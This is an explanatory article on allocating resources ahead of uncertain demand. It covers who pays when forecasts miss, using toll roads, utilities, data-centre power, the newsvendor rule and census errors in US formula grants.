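# Allocating resources on forecasts, and who pays when the forecasts are wrong

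## What it means to commit resources on a forecast

Allocating resources on a forecast means deciding how much to spend or build, and for whom, before anyone knows what people will need. Utilities do this when they start building a power station years before the factories it will serve. Governments do it when they divide a grant using population estimates, and aid agencies do it when they release money ahead of a predicted flood. AI developers do it when they sign contracts for data-centre capacity without knowing how many customers their models will have. They commit early because a power station takes years to build and sandbags are of little use after a flood.

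Some of these forecasts will be wrong, and somebody will lose money or service each time. Who bears the loss depends on contracts, statutes and regulators' habits, often more than on who made the mistake.

### Forecasts, projections and estimates

A forecast is a statement, with or without a probability, about a quantity or event that nobody has yet observed. The OTexts textbook page *Forecasting, planning and goals* distinguishes forecasts from goals, which are what someone would like to happen, and from planning, which is the response to both. If a baker expects to sell 120 loaves on Saturday but buys flour for 200 because she hopes to sell that many, she has mistaken her goal for her forecast.

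A commitment is money or capacity that someone allocates, or a legal duty they take on, before the outcome is known. A baker makes one on Friday night when she mixes dough for 120 loaves to sell on Saturday. She can still change her forecast on Saturday morning, but the ingredients are already used.

A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated trends continue. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimate and projection* (2023) gives the example of a retail chain with 8 stores in its first year, 12 in its second and 18 in its third. The chain has grown by half each year, so the projection for the fourth year is 27. Someone who knows that the owners can afford only two more stores would still project 27, but would forecast 20.

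Allocation rules often use a projection as if it were a forecast, which can lead to large errors. The US Congressional Budget Office (2026), which prepares budget projections for Congress, must by statute leave future changes in law out of its figures, and it does not try to predict unusual changes in administrative policy. In June 2024 it projected $76 billion of customs duties for fiscal year 2025. The government then raised tariffs and collected $195 billion. The projection was 61 percent too low as a forecast, though it may have been a sound estimate of what the old tariffs would have brought in.

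An estimate concerns the present or the past. If 51 percent of the people in a sample are women, a statistician estimates that 51 percent of the population are women. The estimates that matter for grants are population estimates, which update the last census with births, deaths and migration. When an estimate and a projection for the same date disagree, the US Census Bureau prefers the estimate for most purposes.

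### Random error and bias

The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error is an over-forecast and a negative one an under-forecast. Suppose the baker's errors on five Saturdays are +10, −8, +3, −9 and +4 loaves. They add up to zero, although she is typically about seven loaves out, which is the pattern of random error. Now suppose they are +10, +8, +12, +9 and +11. Her forecasts are biased, averaging ten loaves too high, perhaps because she has ignored a new rival across the street. The test for bias in the textbook section *Residual diagnostics* is whether the mean error differs from zero. Once she knows of the bias, she can subtract ten loaves from her forecasts, but she can't correct random error this way.

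Real forecasts usually combine a consistent lean in one direction with scatter. The Congressional Budget Office's revenue projections for 1983 to 2024 missed by an average of 6 percent, ignoring sign, and were too high about as often as too low. Its deficit projections were too high roughly two-thirds of the time. The deficit errors average 0.2 percent of gross domestic product when overestimates and underestimates are allowed to offset each other, and 1.1 percent when sign is ignored, so the lean is much smaller than the scatter. Even the lean is less certain than the two-thirds figure suggests, because forty years is a short record and neighbouring years share the same booms and recessions.

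Random forecast errors average out only for someone who makes many commitments. If a government funds a hundred schools, empty desks in some will offset crowding in others, at least in its budget, though the pupils in the crowded schools are no better off. A town that builds one reservoir has no others to offset an error in its forecast.

### From the forecast to the bill

Commitments of this kind follow a common sequence:

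1. Someone makes a forecast.
2. Someone, often a different party, commits resources on the strength of it.
3. The outcome arrives.
4. The parties correct the allocation, or leave it as it was.
5. Somebody pays the difference.

The American property company Zillow went through all five steps itself. It forecast house prices and used the forecasts to buy homes for resale. In the third quarter of 2021, Michigan Public (2021) reported, it bought 9,680 homes, sold 3,032 and lost about $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it then expected to sell them for. GeekWire put the quarter's adjusted loss for the whole Homes segment at $380.1 million. Nobody was obliged to buy the houses at the old price, so step four did not reduce the loss. Zillow closed the business and cut a quarter of its staff of more than 6,400. Shareholders bore the financial loss, and employees who had made no forecasts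 lost their jobs.

### Who can pay

Zillow was forecaster, buyer and payer at once. More often these are different people, and the loss can fall on any of the following:

- The forecaster, if a contract or a court makes it liable.
- Whoever made the commitment, if nobody else has agreed to cover the loss. On a toll road whose operator lives off the tolls, the World Bank's *Structuring the PPP Contract* places the risk of low traffic on the private operator and its lenders.
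- The other claimants on a fixed budget. Two schools share $1 million by expected enrolment, 600 pupils and 400, and then 500 turn up at each. One school has $100,000 too much, the other has $100,000 too little, and the total looks exactly right.
- Customers or taxpayers. Under what the World Bank calls an availability-based contract, the government pays for a road or a prison as long as it is open and in good order, however few people use it.
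- Lenders and insurers. Lenders pay when the borrower cannot, and insurers when someone has bought cover beforehand.
- People left without service, when the forecast was too low.

Under the World Bank's principle, each such risk goes to the party best able to control it or manage its consequences. The principle is hard to apply to demand, which an operator can influence through better service or marketing but cannot control.

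One bad forecast can cost several of these payers money. Brisbane's Clem7 toll tunnel opened in 2010 and has carried on average less than a quarter of the forecast traffic, according to Maurice Blackburn, the law firm that acted for the tunnel's investors. The engineering company AECOM had made the forecasts. The tunnel cost A$3 billion and sold for A$618 million after its owner failed, according to Infra PPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*. AECOM paid A$280 million to creditors. A separate action by 696 investors settled for A$121 million, which Justice Nicholas approved in the Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016).

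Those two sums come to about a sixth of the gap between the tunnel's cost and its sale price. That gap is a crude measure of the loss, but the comparison suggests that owners and lenders absorbed most of it. The split of the A$121 million between AECOM and the other parties is confidential, and the settlement included no admissions.

After about four years of work, the investors' legal costs of A$19.2 million came out of the settlement. They had to allege not only that AECOM's forecasts were wrong, but also that it had no reasonable grounds for them and had withheld material information. The offer document summarised AECOM's "base" forecast, meant for buyers of shares in the project, and left out the more conservative one meant for lenders.

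### A plant for 100 units when 60 arrive

Suppose a plant costs $100 million and can serve 100 units of demand, where a unit might be a factory or a block of flats. Ignoring running costs and interest, the plant pays for itself if all 100 units arrive and each pays $1 million. If only 60 arrive, they bring in $60 million, and a rule determines who pays the remaining $40 million.

| Rule | What each of the 60 pays | Who pays the missing $40 million |
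|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | $1.67 million | The 60 users |
| Fixed price | $1 million | The builder, then its lenders |
| Take-or-pay for all 100 units | $1 million | The buyers who reserved the 40 unused units |
| Later true-up | $1 million, then a further $0.67 million | The 60 users, some time afterwards |

Pass-through is an arrangement that lets whoever made the commitment recover its cost from customers or taxpayers. If a builder spends $100 million expecting 100 users and only 60 sign up, it charges each of them about $1.67 million instead of $1 million. The higher price may drive users away, and if 10 leave, the remaining 50 owe $2 million each.

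American electric utilities can get around that problem by spreading the loss over all their other customers. If the system has 1,000 other units, the $40 million comes to about $38,000 each, which few will notice. Most of it falls on people who had nothing to do with the plant. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) treats such a loss as a stranded cost, the unrecovered cost of an asset whose expected users did not come or did not stay. According to the commission, regulators usually let the utility record such costs and recover them through future rates. They may first hold a prudence review to decide whether the spending was reasonable. If the regulator rejected $10 million as imprudent, the utility's owners would bear that amount and customers would bear the other $30 million.

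Users who connect and then leave cause the same problem. In testimony quoted in the New Mexico report, Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents household ratepayers, told state legislators that customers pay for a new power line over several decades. If a data centre leaves after ten years, the people still connected pay for the rest of the line.

Under a fixed price, the builder cannot raise the $1 million charge and bears the loss. How that loss is divided between owners and lenders depends on how the builder raised the money. If the owners put in $30 million and borrowed $70 million, the $60 million of revenue goes to the lenders, who are still owed $10 million, and the owners lose their entire investment. A builder who anticipates this risk will charge more from the start. At $1.2 million a unit, the 60 users pay $72 million, which reduces the shortfall from $40 million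 to $28 million. The World Bank expects private partners to charge a similar premium for technology risks that they cannot price, and the same reasoning applies to demand. A fixed price therefore protects users from later increases, but they may pay for that protection through a higher initial price.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for a reserved quantity whether or not it is used. Such contracts cover the 40 unused units only if buyers signed for them before construction and remain solvent. If the buyers of ten unused units go bankrupt, the builder bears that $10 million loss. Contracts differ in how much of the reserved quantity they cover. A minimum revenue guarantee also splits the loss: if a government guaranteed the plant $80 million, taxpayers would pay $20 million and the builder would lose $20 million. The party that signs may not be the one that finally pays. Public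 utilities sign take-or-pay contracts with power generators, and the World Bank warns that they can end up paying for more electricity than they need, a cost they will try to recover from their customers or the state.

A true-up is a later payment or refund that replaces the forecast figure with the actual one. The builder first bills $1 million a unit, as if all 100 were coming, and sends the 60 users a second bill once it has counted them. They end up paying what they would have paid under pass-through. Until then, the builder has to finance the missing $40 million, which costs $2 million a year at 5 percent interest. Users who leave before the second bill may avoid paying it, and if five do, the other 55 owe about $727,000 each. A different agreement could send the second bill to a public fund, so a true-up clause also needs to specify who pays.

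### The same plant when 140 arrive

If the forecast is too low instead, the plant still serves 100 units, but another 40 units of demand go unserved. Each unit served pays $1 million, so the builder recovers its $100 million. There is no shortfall on anyone's books, so there is no cost to pass through and nothing for a true-up to adjust. Under take-or-pay, the buyers who reserved capacity get it.

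The forty unserved users each lose the value of the service to them, less the $1 million they would have paid for it. If a unit is worth $3 million to its user, each loses $2 million, and the shortage costs $80 million, twice the loss from the empty plant. If a unit is worth only $1.2 million, the shortage costs $8 million. How large a plant to build depends heavily on which value is closer to the truth, and neither appears in any accounts. The users who are served may also pay more. If the builder sells to the highest bidders and the price rises to $1.5 million, those 100 users pay $150 million for a plant that cost $100 million.

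Since no ledger holds the cost of a shortage, someone has to ask the people who would suffer it. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, commissioned such a survey. In Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), the consultancy asked households what they would pay to avoid a power cut and asked businesses what one would cost them. For a one-hour cut on a weekday afternoon without notice, the answers worked out as follows, per megawatt-hour not supplied:

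| Customers | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Households | $3,964 |
| Small businesses | $666,907 |
| Medium and large businesses | $22,721 |
| Whole region, weighted by use | $35,685 |

The Texas utility commission adopted the regional figure in August 2024, Utility Dive reported. The figure is much less certain than its five digits suggest. The commission's interim value was $25,000, which came from a model that relied on other studies. Brattle's own figure rises to $61,394 if it leaves out customers who connect directly to the high-voltage network, who seldom lose power in the same way. The small-business figure is so large because Brattle divided a moderate cost per power cut by a very small amount of electricity. Only 3 percent of the households invited in the parts of Texas with competing retailers completed the survey, although the total number of responses beat the target. The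 cost of a one-hour cut is also a poor guide to what a factory loses when it cannot get a connection at all. Still, the differences between customers matter for the question of who pays, because the same shortage costs very different amounts depending on whom the operator cuts off.

A shortage also leaves unmet demand out of the data used for the next forecast. The plant's meters read 100 whether demand was 100 or 140. Shops have the same problem. Their sales equal demand or stock, whichever is smaller, so their records understate demand on the busiest days. Statisticians call such data censored, and *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) notes that the amount of missing demand depends on how much the shop chose to stock.

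Suppose a shop's weekly demand alternates between 80 and 140, an average of 110. If it stocks 100, it records sales of 80 and 100, an average of 90. If it then stocks 90, its recorded average falls to 85, and if it stocks 85, to 82.5. Its stock drifts towards 80 while average demand stays at 110, yet each forecast matches the sales data. Correcting for the missing demand can help. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) reports that a statistical model that allowed for stockouts lost fewer sales in a simulated stocking policy while tying up less money in stock, but calls for tests on real data from different industries.

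Without such a model, a planner can count the customers it turned away or keep a waiting list. Waiting lists tend to overstate demand, because joining one is cheap and an applicant can join several. A California State Assembly committee paper on data centres warns that overstated or duplicative demand projections can lead utilities to buy power and build lines that nobody needs, and that customers bear the cost.

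## How much to commit when the forecast is uncertain

Even a planner who knows how likely each level of demand is has to choose one quantity to build or buy. The average forecast is rarely the best choice, because being one unit short seldom costs the same as having one unit idle.

O'Reilly's *The DNA of Supply Chains* gives the example of a drug company that stocks a perishable antibiotic. Each unit left over spoils, costing $50, and each unit short has to come by air freight, costing $150. Suppose the company stocks the average demand, and demand is equally likely to be above or below that. One more unit would have an even chance of saving $150 or wasting $50, so it would save $50 on average. The company should therefore stock more than the average demand.

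### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let cu be the cost of each unit the planner is short and co the cost of each idle unit. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* find the best quantity by considering one unit at a time. Suppose the planner has committed to Q units, and F(Q) is the probability that demand will be Q or less.

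1. With probability F(Q), nobody needs another unit, and adding one costs co.
2. With probability 1 − F(Q), somebody does need it, and adding it saves cu.
3. The extra unit is worth adding as long as cu × (1 − F(Q)) is greater than co × F(Q).
4. Each added unit raises F(Q), so the expected saving shrinks and the expected waste grows. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when F(Q) = cu / (cu + co).

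The planner should therefore commit up to the cu/(cu + co) quantile of the demand distribution. If cu is 3 and co is 1, that means committing enough to cover demand with 75 percent probability. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* gives a short proof that no other quantity has a lower expected cost, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the two costs are equal, the best commitment is the median, which equals the average when the distribution is symmetric.

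The modern treatment goes back to *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951), which covers hospitals and government agencies as well as businesses. Some earlier writers had told planners to pick an acceptable probability of running out and stock accordingly. *Optimal Inventory Policy* points out that any such probability implies a judgement about how much damage a shortage does. A planner who accepts only a 1 percent chance of a shortage is acting as if being one unit short were 99 times as bad as having one unit idle.

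In an example from the MIT notes, a gift shop orders dated Christmas ornaments in July for $55 each, sells them for $80, and clears any leftovers in January for $40. A missed sale costs it $25 and a leftover costs it $15, so the quantile is 25/40, or 62.5 percent. The shop expects demand for 5, 6, 7 or 8 ornaments, with probabilities of 20, 25, 30 and 25 percent. The chance that demand is 6 or fewer is 45 percent and the chance that it is 7 or fewer is 75 percent, so the shop should order 7, the smallest order that reaches the quantile. Its expected profit is $142 if it orders 6, $149 if it orders 7 and $144 if it orders 8.

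For larger quantities, planners often assume that demand follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. If the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, demand falls between 80 and 120 about two-thirds of the time. With cu = 3 and co = 1, the best amount to commit is the 75th percentile, which is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, or about 113. Shortages and idle units together then cost 25.4 on average, compared with 31.9 if the planner commits exactly 100. The planner adds the 13 extra units because demand is uncertain, and would add only 7 if the standard deviation were 10.

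The best commitment can also be below the average. In the plant example, an idle unit costs $1 million, and the loss to an unserved user depends on what the service is worth. With the same bell curve, the best plant has about 109 units if that loss is $2 million and about 81 if it is $0.2 million.

When the total is fixed, the planner must decide how much to cut each claimant's request. The MIT notes describe a newsstand that would like to stock 123, 82 and 36 copies of three journals but has room for only 200. If it cuts all three orders by the same proportion, it has a 71 percent chance of meeting demand for the most popular journal and a 75 percent chance for the least popular, whose sales are the least predictable for their size. Since a missed sale costs the same for each journal, the newsstand does better by giving all three the same chance, about 72 percent. In this example, the two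 methods differ by only a copy or two per journal.

### When others pay for idle units

The rule uses the costs the decision-maker bears. Suppose the planner in the normal example can pass 80 percent of the cost of idle units on to customers. Its cost per idle unit, co, falls from 1 to 0.2, the quantile rises to 3/3.2, or about 94 percent, and it commits to 131 units instead of 113. The division of costs therefore affects how much the planner commits, as well as who pays afterwards.

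Customers still pay the other 80 percent of the idle cost. At 113 units, the planner's own average cost would be 12.2 and its customers' 13.2. At 131, the planner's cost falls to 7.9 and the customers' rises to 25.0. Their combined cost is then 32.9, more than if the planner had ignored uncertainty and built for the average. A planner who could pass on the whole cost of idle units would have no reason to stop adding them.

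The decision depends only on the ratio of the idle cost to the shortage cost, so a planner that bore half of each would still choose 113.

In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) recommends how much generating capacity the government should buy at auction, and a panel of experts reviews its advice. In the *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (DESNZ, 2026), the panel noted that NESO would lose some reputation in a blackout but bears none of the cost of buying too much. The panel presumes that any system operator in that position will lean slightly towards buying extra, though it has no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited its position.

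The government's standard allows an average of three hours a year in which supply falls short of demand. Since 2014, NESO's recommendations and ministers' decisions have aimed for fewer. The rule predicts this when the decision-maker doesn't pay for idle plant, but the pattern is weak evidence that cost-shifting is the cause. Ministers have broadly endorsed the purchases, and they answer to voters for bills as well as blackouts. Three reviews of the scheme have also described its approach as cost-effective.

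### When others suffer the shortage

A planner who bears the full cost of idle units but little of the cost of a shortage will commit too little. If the planner in the normal example bears only a tenth of the shortage cost, cu is 0.3, the quantile is 0.3/1.3, or 23 percent, and the planner commits to 85 units.

| Who bears the costs | Planner's cu | Planner's co | Commitment | Average cost to everyone |
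|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner bears both in full | 3 | 1 | 113 | 25.4 |
| Planner passes on 80% of the idle cost | 3 | 0.2 | 131 | 32.9 |
| Planner bears 10% of the shortage cost | 0.3 | 1 | 85 | 54.9 |

Under-commitment does more damage here because being one unit short costs three times as much as having one idle. If idle units cost more than shortages, pass-through would do more damage.

Shops and their suppliers have a mild version of this problem. Katok and Wu (2009), in *Contracting in Supply Chains*, use a product that costs 3 to make and sells for 12, with demand equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the supplier owned the shop, it would lose 9 on each missed sale and 3 on each leftover, so it would stock 75 units. An independent shop pays a wholesale price, and the supplier profits most by charging 7.5. The shop then loses only 4.5 on each missed sale but 7.5 on each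 leftover, so by the same reasoning it orders 37.5 units. The supplier also loses profit on every sale the shop misses, but the shop has no reason to count that loss.

The supplier can correct this by taking on some of the idle cost. If it still charges 7.5 but refunds 6 for each unsold unit, a leftover costs the shop only 1.5, and the shop orders 75. Average combined profit rises by a third, from about 253 to 337.5. Pasternack proved that a refund has to be partial to produce the best order, because the shop orders too little with no refund and has no reason to limit its order with a full refund on everything (*Optimal Pricing and Return Policies for Perishable Commodities*, 1985). Record companies used to refund shops in full for every unsold record, until several limited full refunds to around 20 percent, according to a 1982 newspaper report that Pasternack cites.

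The same reasoning supports some pass-through. If a utility bears only a tenth of what a power shortage costs its customers, letting it pass on nine-tenths of its idle cost would bring it back to the 75th percentile. That works only if the regulator knows both shares, which the utility has an interest in misstating. Some regulators therefore offer a menu of contracts designed to get an honest forecast from the utility.

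People respond to these incentives less than the formula predicts. Katok and Wu had 200 participants play the shop or the supplier against a computer for 200 rounds each. Sharing the idle cost raised combined profits, but by less than the theory predicted, and participants playing the supplier did not offer the terms that would have raised those profits most. Earlier experiments they review found that people tend to order between the best quantity and the average demand. Participants earned about $19 on average, so the results are only a rough guide to how a utility's board would behave. They do suggest that 131 and 85 overstate how far real planners would stray from 113.

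### Committing in stages

So far the planner has had only one chance to commit, but many commitments can be split, which lets the planner see some of the demand before paying for the rest. Suppose 60 units are certain to be needed, there is a 50 percent chance that another 40 will be, and each unit costs 1 now or 10 percent more later. Building all 100 now costs 100. Building 60 now and the other 40 later, only if they are needed, costs 60 plus half of 44, or 82 on average. The value of waiting is therefore 18, before subtracting any cost of delay.

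That cost can outweigh the saving. If the extra demand arrives, 40 users have to wait while the planner builds. If the wait costs each of them 0.9, the average cost of staging rises by 18 and its advantage disappears. Postponing a unit lowers the average cost only if the probability of needing it, multiplied by the sum of its later price and the cost of the delay, is less than its price today. With a 10 percent premium and no cost of delay, the planner should wait unless the chance of needing the unit is above 91 percent. If the delay costs 0.5 per unit, that threshold falls to about 63 percent.

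Waiting is a mistake when the planner will almost certainly need the capacity, when capacity will be scarce or much more expensive later, or when people will be seriously harmed in the meantime. Waiting also gains nothing if the planner will know no more later. A small first stage can even hide the information the planner is waiting for, because the meters at a full plant don't record the customers it turned away. If the losses from delay fall on those customers, the planner is likely to wait too long.

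Britain auctions electricity capacity in two stages but holds back very little for the second. The government buys most of the capacity about four years ahead and tops it up one year ahead. For the winter of 2030/31, the energy minister set a target of 41.4 gigawatts and kept back 0.5 gigawatts for the later auction, according to Shanks (2026), in *Security of Electricity Supply*. The expert panel supported early buying because a large late purchase might face few sellers and a high price. Over the past five years, an average of 1.8 gigawatts of the capacity expected at the four-year stage failed to appear, so NESO added 2 gigawatts to its recommendation for that stage. Because this shortfall happens every year, it is close to certain, and waiting would reveal little more about it.

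*AI for AI* (2026) applies staging to power for data centres. It models new data centres as arriving at random, about 26 a year, each adding 225 megawatts of demand. The investor adds supply only when the next addition's value exceeds a cost threshold, which happens mostly when supply is low and data-centre demand is high. Each addition also reduces what the investor earns from existing supply, so a large and valuable portfolio is not a reason to keep building. The model finds the best stopping point for the investor, but customers who are short of power might want more supply.

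### Limits of the rule

*The Newsvendor Problem* (Porteus, 2008) describes a planner who knows the economic consequences of having too much or too little. The planner also needs a probability distribution for demand, which is itself a forecast. If the true standard deviation in the normal example is 40 instead of 20, a commitment of 113 covers demand only 63 percent of the time, and the planner should have committed 127. The British panel found it hard to tell how NESO had chosen its probability distributions or treated extreme outcomes. It also warned that 34 years of past weather may be too few to show the worst winters.

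A planner who distrusts the probabilities can choose a commitment without them. NESO uses a method called least-worst regret, which compares each possible commitment with the best one for each of several scenarios and picks the one whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the scenarios are demand of 80, 100 and 140, with cu = 3 and co = 1. A commitment of 125 is 45 too many in the low scenario and 15 too few in the high one, so its regret is 45 in both. Any other commitment has a larger regret in one of them. The choice depends only on the lowest and highest scenarios, so adding a scenario of 180 raises the commitment to 155, however unlikely that scenario is.

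The newsvendor rule can also have the opposite problem and give extreme outcomes too little weight. It assumes that every unit short costs the same, so its answer stays at the 75th percentile, 113, even if the worst 1 percent of outcomes are ten times as large as the planner thought. That assumption fails for long power cuts. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) starts from the standard value of lost load, the measure that Brattle estimated for Texas, and adds harms that arise only when the power stays off for a long time. Averages can also hide long shortages, since three hours of shortage every year and thirty hours once a decade both meet a three-hour standard. In *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition*, Frontier Economics and LCP Delta warned the British government that the standard may not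 be sufficient for the risks of a decarbonised grid.

The two costs may also fall on people whose losses are hard to compare. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) derived the three-hour standard by the same reasoning as the newsvendor rule. An extra megawatt of generating capacity cost £47,180 a year and saved customers £16,950 for each hour they needed it, so it was worth having if they needed it for more than 2.78 hours a year. The £16,950 was an average of the values for households and small businesses, weighted by how much electricity each used. The household value alone would have given 4.59 hours, and the small-business value alone 1.33.

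Those values came from a survey that asked people what payment they would accept for a power cut and what they would pay to avoid one. The government used the payments they would accept, which were larger. Elia (2024), the Belgian grid operator, lists standards of 0.99 hours a year for Sweden, 2.77 for Germany and 15 for Czechia under a common European method based on the same two costs. Adding up money values also treats a pound lost by a factory as equal to a pound lost by a household that cannot heat its home, and the newsvendor rule cannot settle whether that is right.

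## Grants shared out by population counts and projections

A legislature that shares out a grant has often fixed the total already, so population figures only affect how it is divided, whereas a planner who builds a power station chooses how much to build. In fiscal year 2000, the US government gave state and local governments about $332 billion in grants, more than 85 percent of it by formula, according to *Formula Grants* (2003) from GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress.

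### How a formula grant works

A formula grant is a payment that a government calculates by applying a published rule to data such as population and income. If the budget is fixed, each place receives:

budget × (its measured need ÷ the measured need of all places)

Congress sets the total for the Social Services Block Grant each year (about $1.7 billion in 2002), and a state with 3 percent of the national population receives 3 percent of it.

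Suppose three towns with 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 residents share $100 million in proportion to population. They should receive $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. If the census misses 2 percent of the people in the first town, it counts 490,000 residents there and 990,000 in all three towns. The first town then receives about $49.5 million, and the other two gain about $303,000 and $202,000.

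If the census had missed 2 percent of the people in all three towns, each would have received the right amount. A place gains or loses money depending on how its error compares with everyone else's. The US Census Bureau found in 2000 that it had underestimated the population of every state during the 1990s. Correcting the figures still took money away from 28 states, because the Bureau had underestimated their populations by less than the national average.

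Matching grants have no fixed total. Medicaid, which pays for health care for low-income people, is the largest American example. Each state decides what to spend, and the federal government reimburses a percentage of it. If a population error lowers that percentage, the state loses money and the federal treasury saves it, while other states' grants hardly change.

### Counts, estimates and projections

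Every ten years, the US Census Bureau tries to count everyone as of a single day, and it makes yearly estimates in between. Those estimates use births, deaths and moves, and moves are the hardest to measure.

Each estimate starts from the one before, so small errors in the same direction accumulate. During the 1990s, the Bureau estimated that the population was growing by 1.0 percent a year, but the 2000 census implied 1.2 percent. By April 2000, its estimate was 6.8 million people, or 2.5 percent, below the census count. The Bureau calls this gap the error of closure. At the 1990 census, it was 1.5 million people, or 0.6 percent.

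Part of the gap in 2000 arose because the 1990 census had a larger net undercount, 1.62 percent against 1.18 percent in 2000, so the yearly estimates started from a base that was too low. The rest arose mainly because the Bureau had underestimated international migration. The gap was 0.3 percent in West Virginia, 7.5 percent in Nevada and 10.2 percent in the District of Columbia, and this unevenness moved money between states.

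A projection adds further error. If a government uses a 2028 projection that starts from a 2022 estimate, the figure includes any error in that estimate, plus any error that arises if births, deaths and moves depart from the assumed trend over the six years.

### A 2 percent undercount in Medicaid

The federal government pays a larger share of Medicaid in poorer states. Seeskin and Spencer (2015), in *Effects of Census Accuracy on Apportionment of Congress*, write the formula as:

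federal share = 1 − 0.45 × (state income per head ÷ national income per head)²

The share can't fall below 50 percent or rise above 83 percent. A state with exactly the national income per head gets 55 percent.

Take a state whose income per head is 0.9 of the national figure and which spends $10 billion on Medicaid.

1. The square of 0.9 is 0.81, and 0.45 times that is 0.3645. The federal share should be about 63.5 percent.
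2. The census misses 2 percent of the state's residents. Total income comes from other data and doesn't change, so the same income is divided among fewer people, and the ratio rises from 0.9 to 0.918.
3. The square of 0.918 is 0.843, and 0.45 times that is 0.380. The federal share falls to about 62.0 percent.
4. The state receives about $150 million less.

The undercount makes the state look richer than it is. Either its taxpayers must pay the $150 million, or its Medicaid patients get less care.

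If the census missed those people, the error stays in the yearly estimates until the next census. At constant spending, ten years of that error would cost the state $1.5 billion. An error in a single year's estimate costs less because the formula averages income per head over three years. The same 2 percent error in only one of those years would cost about $50 million a year while that year stayed in the average.

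The loss also depends on how rich the state is. A state with 0.7 times the national income per head would lose 0.9 percentage points from the same undercount, and one at the national average would lose 1.9. Above about 1.05 times the national average, a state would lose nothing because of the 50 percent floor. For a state at 1.2, the formula gives a share of 35.2 percent, or 32.5 percent with the undercount, and the floor raises both to 50 percent. Connecticut's share for fiscal year 2002 would have been 15 percent without the floor, so a state like that could have a large undercount without losing any Medicaid money.

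### How much money census errors move

For its 2003 study, GAO calculated what Medicaid, two child-welfare programmes and the Social Services Block Grant would pay each state under two sets of population figures for the same year, one carried forward from the 1990 census and the other based on the 2000 census. In the first year of the correction to 2000 census figures, the 28 states with below-average corrections lost a total of $380.3 million, and the other 23 gained $388.8 million (GAO counts the District of Columbia as a state). The two sums differ because three of the four programmes have no fixed total.

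| State | Correction to population | Change in funding, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.3% | −119.4 |
| Ohio | 0.8% | −96.6 |
| California | 1.1% | −2.8 |
| New York | 3.9% | +1.6 |
| Florida | 4.7% | +125.6 |
| Nevada | 7.5% | +15.1 |

The $380 million loss was about a third of 1 percent of what the four programmes paid out, but Michigan and Ohio bore 57 percent of it. The 50 percent floor protected California from losing about $305 million from the three matching programmes, so its whole loss came from the block grant, which has no floor. The study covers only one year and four of 172 programmes, although those four paid out almost half of all formula money.

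The 2000 census had errors of its own. The Census Bureau had checked it with a separate survey, and GAO's *Federal Assistance* (2006) recalculated funding for Medicaid and the block grant using the survey's population estimates. Seventeen states would have received a total of $368 million less from Medicaid, a loss equal to 0.23 percent of federal Medicaid payments, and 22 would have received $208.5 million more. The Bureau had found the survey's estimates too flawed to use, so GAO presented the results only to illustrate how sensitive the grants are to population figures.

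Seeskin and Spencer wanted to know how much accuracy in the 2020 census would be worth. Their method was to assume a level of error and follow it through the formulas:

1. They selected 18 of 140 federal programmes that used population or income data, including the eight largest, and weighted them to represent all 140, which paid out about $446 billion in 2007.
2. They simulated 5,000 censuses, each with random errors in the state populations.
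3. They ran the formulas on each simulated census and compared the results with what the formulas would have paid on perfect data.
4. They added up the differences for all states, ignoring sign.

Seeskin and Spencer found that a typical error of 1 percent in each state's population would misallocate about $2 billion a year, and a 4 percent error about $8 billion. These totals count a dollar twice if it goes to Ohio when it should have gone to Florida, so they aren't directly comparable with GAO's $380 million. Seeskin and Spencer also made several simplifications that probably overstate the effect, such as assuming that a census error carries over in full to every later estimate.

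The amount of money misallocated depends heavily on which states have the errors. In one simulation, errors of 5 percent in the ten largest states, with none elsewhere, misallocated about $4.9 billion of Medicaid money. The same errors in only the ten smallest states misallocated $0.3 billion. Similar errors in every state did much less harm, as in the example of the three towns.

New data errors did not affect the federal highway programme's allocations, because Congress had tied each state's allocation to its past share. That also preserves any flaws in the old shares. The simulations can't detect those flaws because they treat the formula's result on perfect data as correct, even where the formula measures need poorly.

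The US Census Bureau checked the 2020 census with its *2020 Post-Enumeration Survey*, which interviewed a separate sample of households and matched them to census records. In 2022 it reported statistically significant errors in 14 states. The census had undercounted six, from Texas at 1.9 percent to Arkansas at 5.0 percent, and overcounted eight, from Ohio at 1.5 percent to Hawaii at 6.8 percent. The Bureau tests at the 10 percent level, so chance alone would produce about five such results among the 50 states and Washington, DC, well below the 14 it found. One or two of the smaller errors may still be noise.

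Several of the 14 errors are larger than the 2 percent in the Medicaid example. The survey estimated Mississippi's undercount at 4.1 percent. A state with an undercount that large and income per head at 70 percent of the national figure would lose about 1.9 percentage points of its Medicaid share.

### Thresholds and hold-harmless rules

Many grants have a threshold, a level of measured need below which a place gets nothing. Many also have a hold-harmless rule, which stops a grant from falling, or from falling by more than a set amount, when the data change. Some grants rely on data from sample surveys, which question only some households, so their results vary randomly around the truth. Zaslavsky and Schirm (2002), in *Interactions Between Survey Estimates and Federal Funding Formulas*, found that under these rules the errors in the grants may not average out even when the survey errors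 do.

Suppose a programme pays $1 million a year to any county where the measured poverty rate is at least 15 percent. One county's true rate is 14 percent, and its survey estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point. It has a 16 percent chance of measuring 15 or more, so it receives $160,000 a year on average, although it is entitled to nothing. A county with a true rate of 16 percent loses $160,000 a year on average. With a less accurate survey, whose standard error is 2 points, each county ends up on the wrong side of the line 31 percent of the time.

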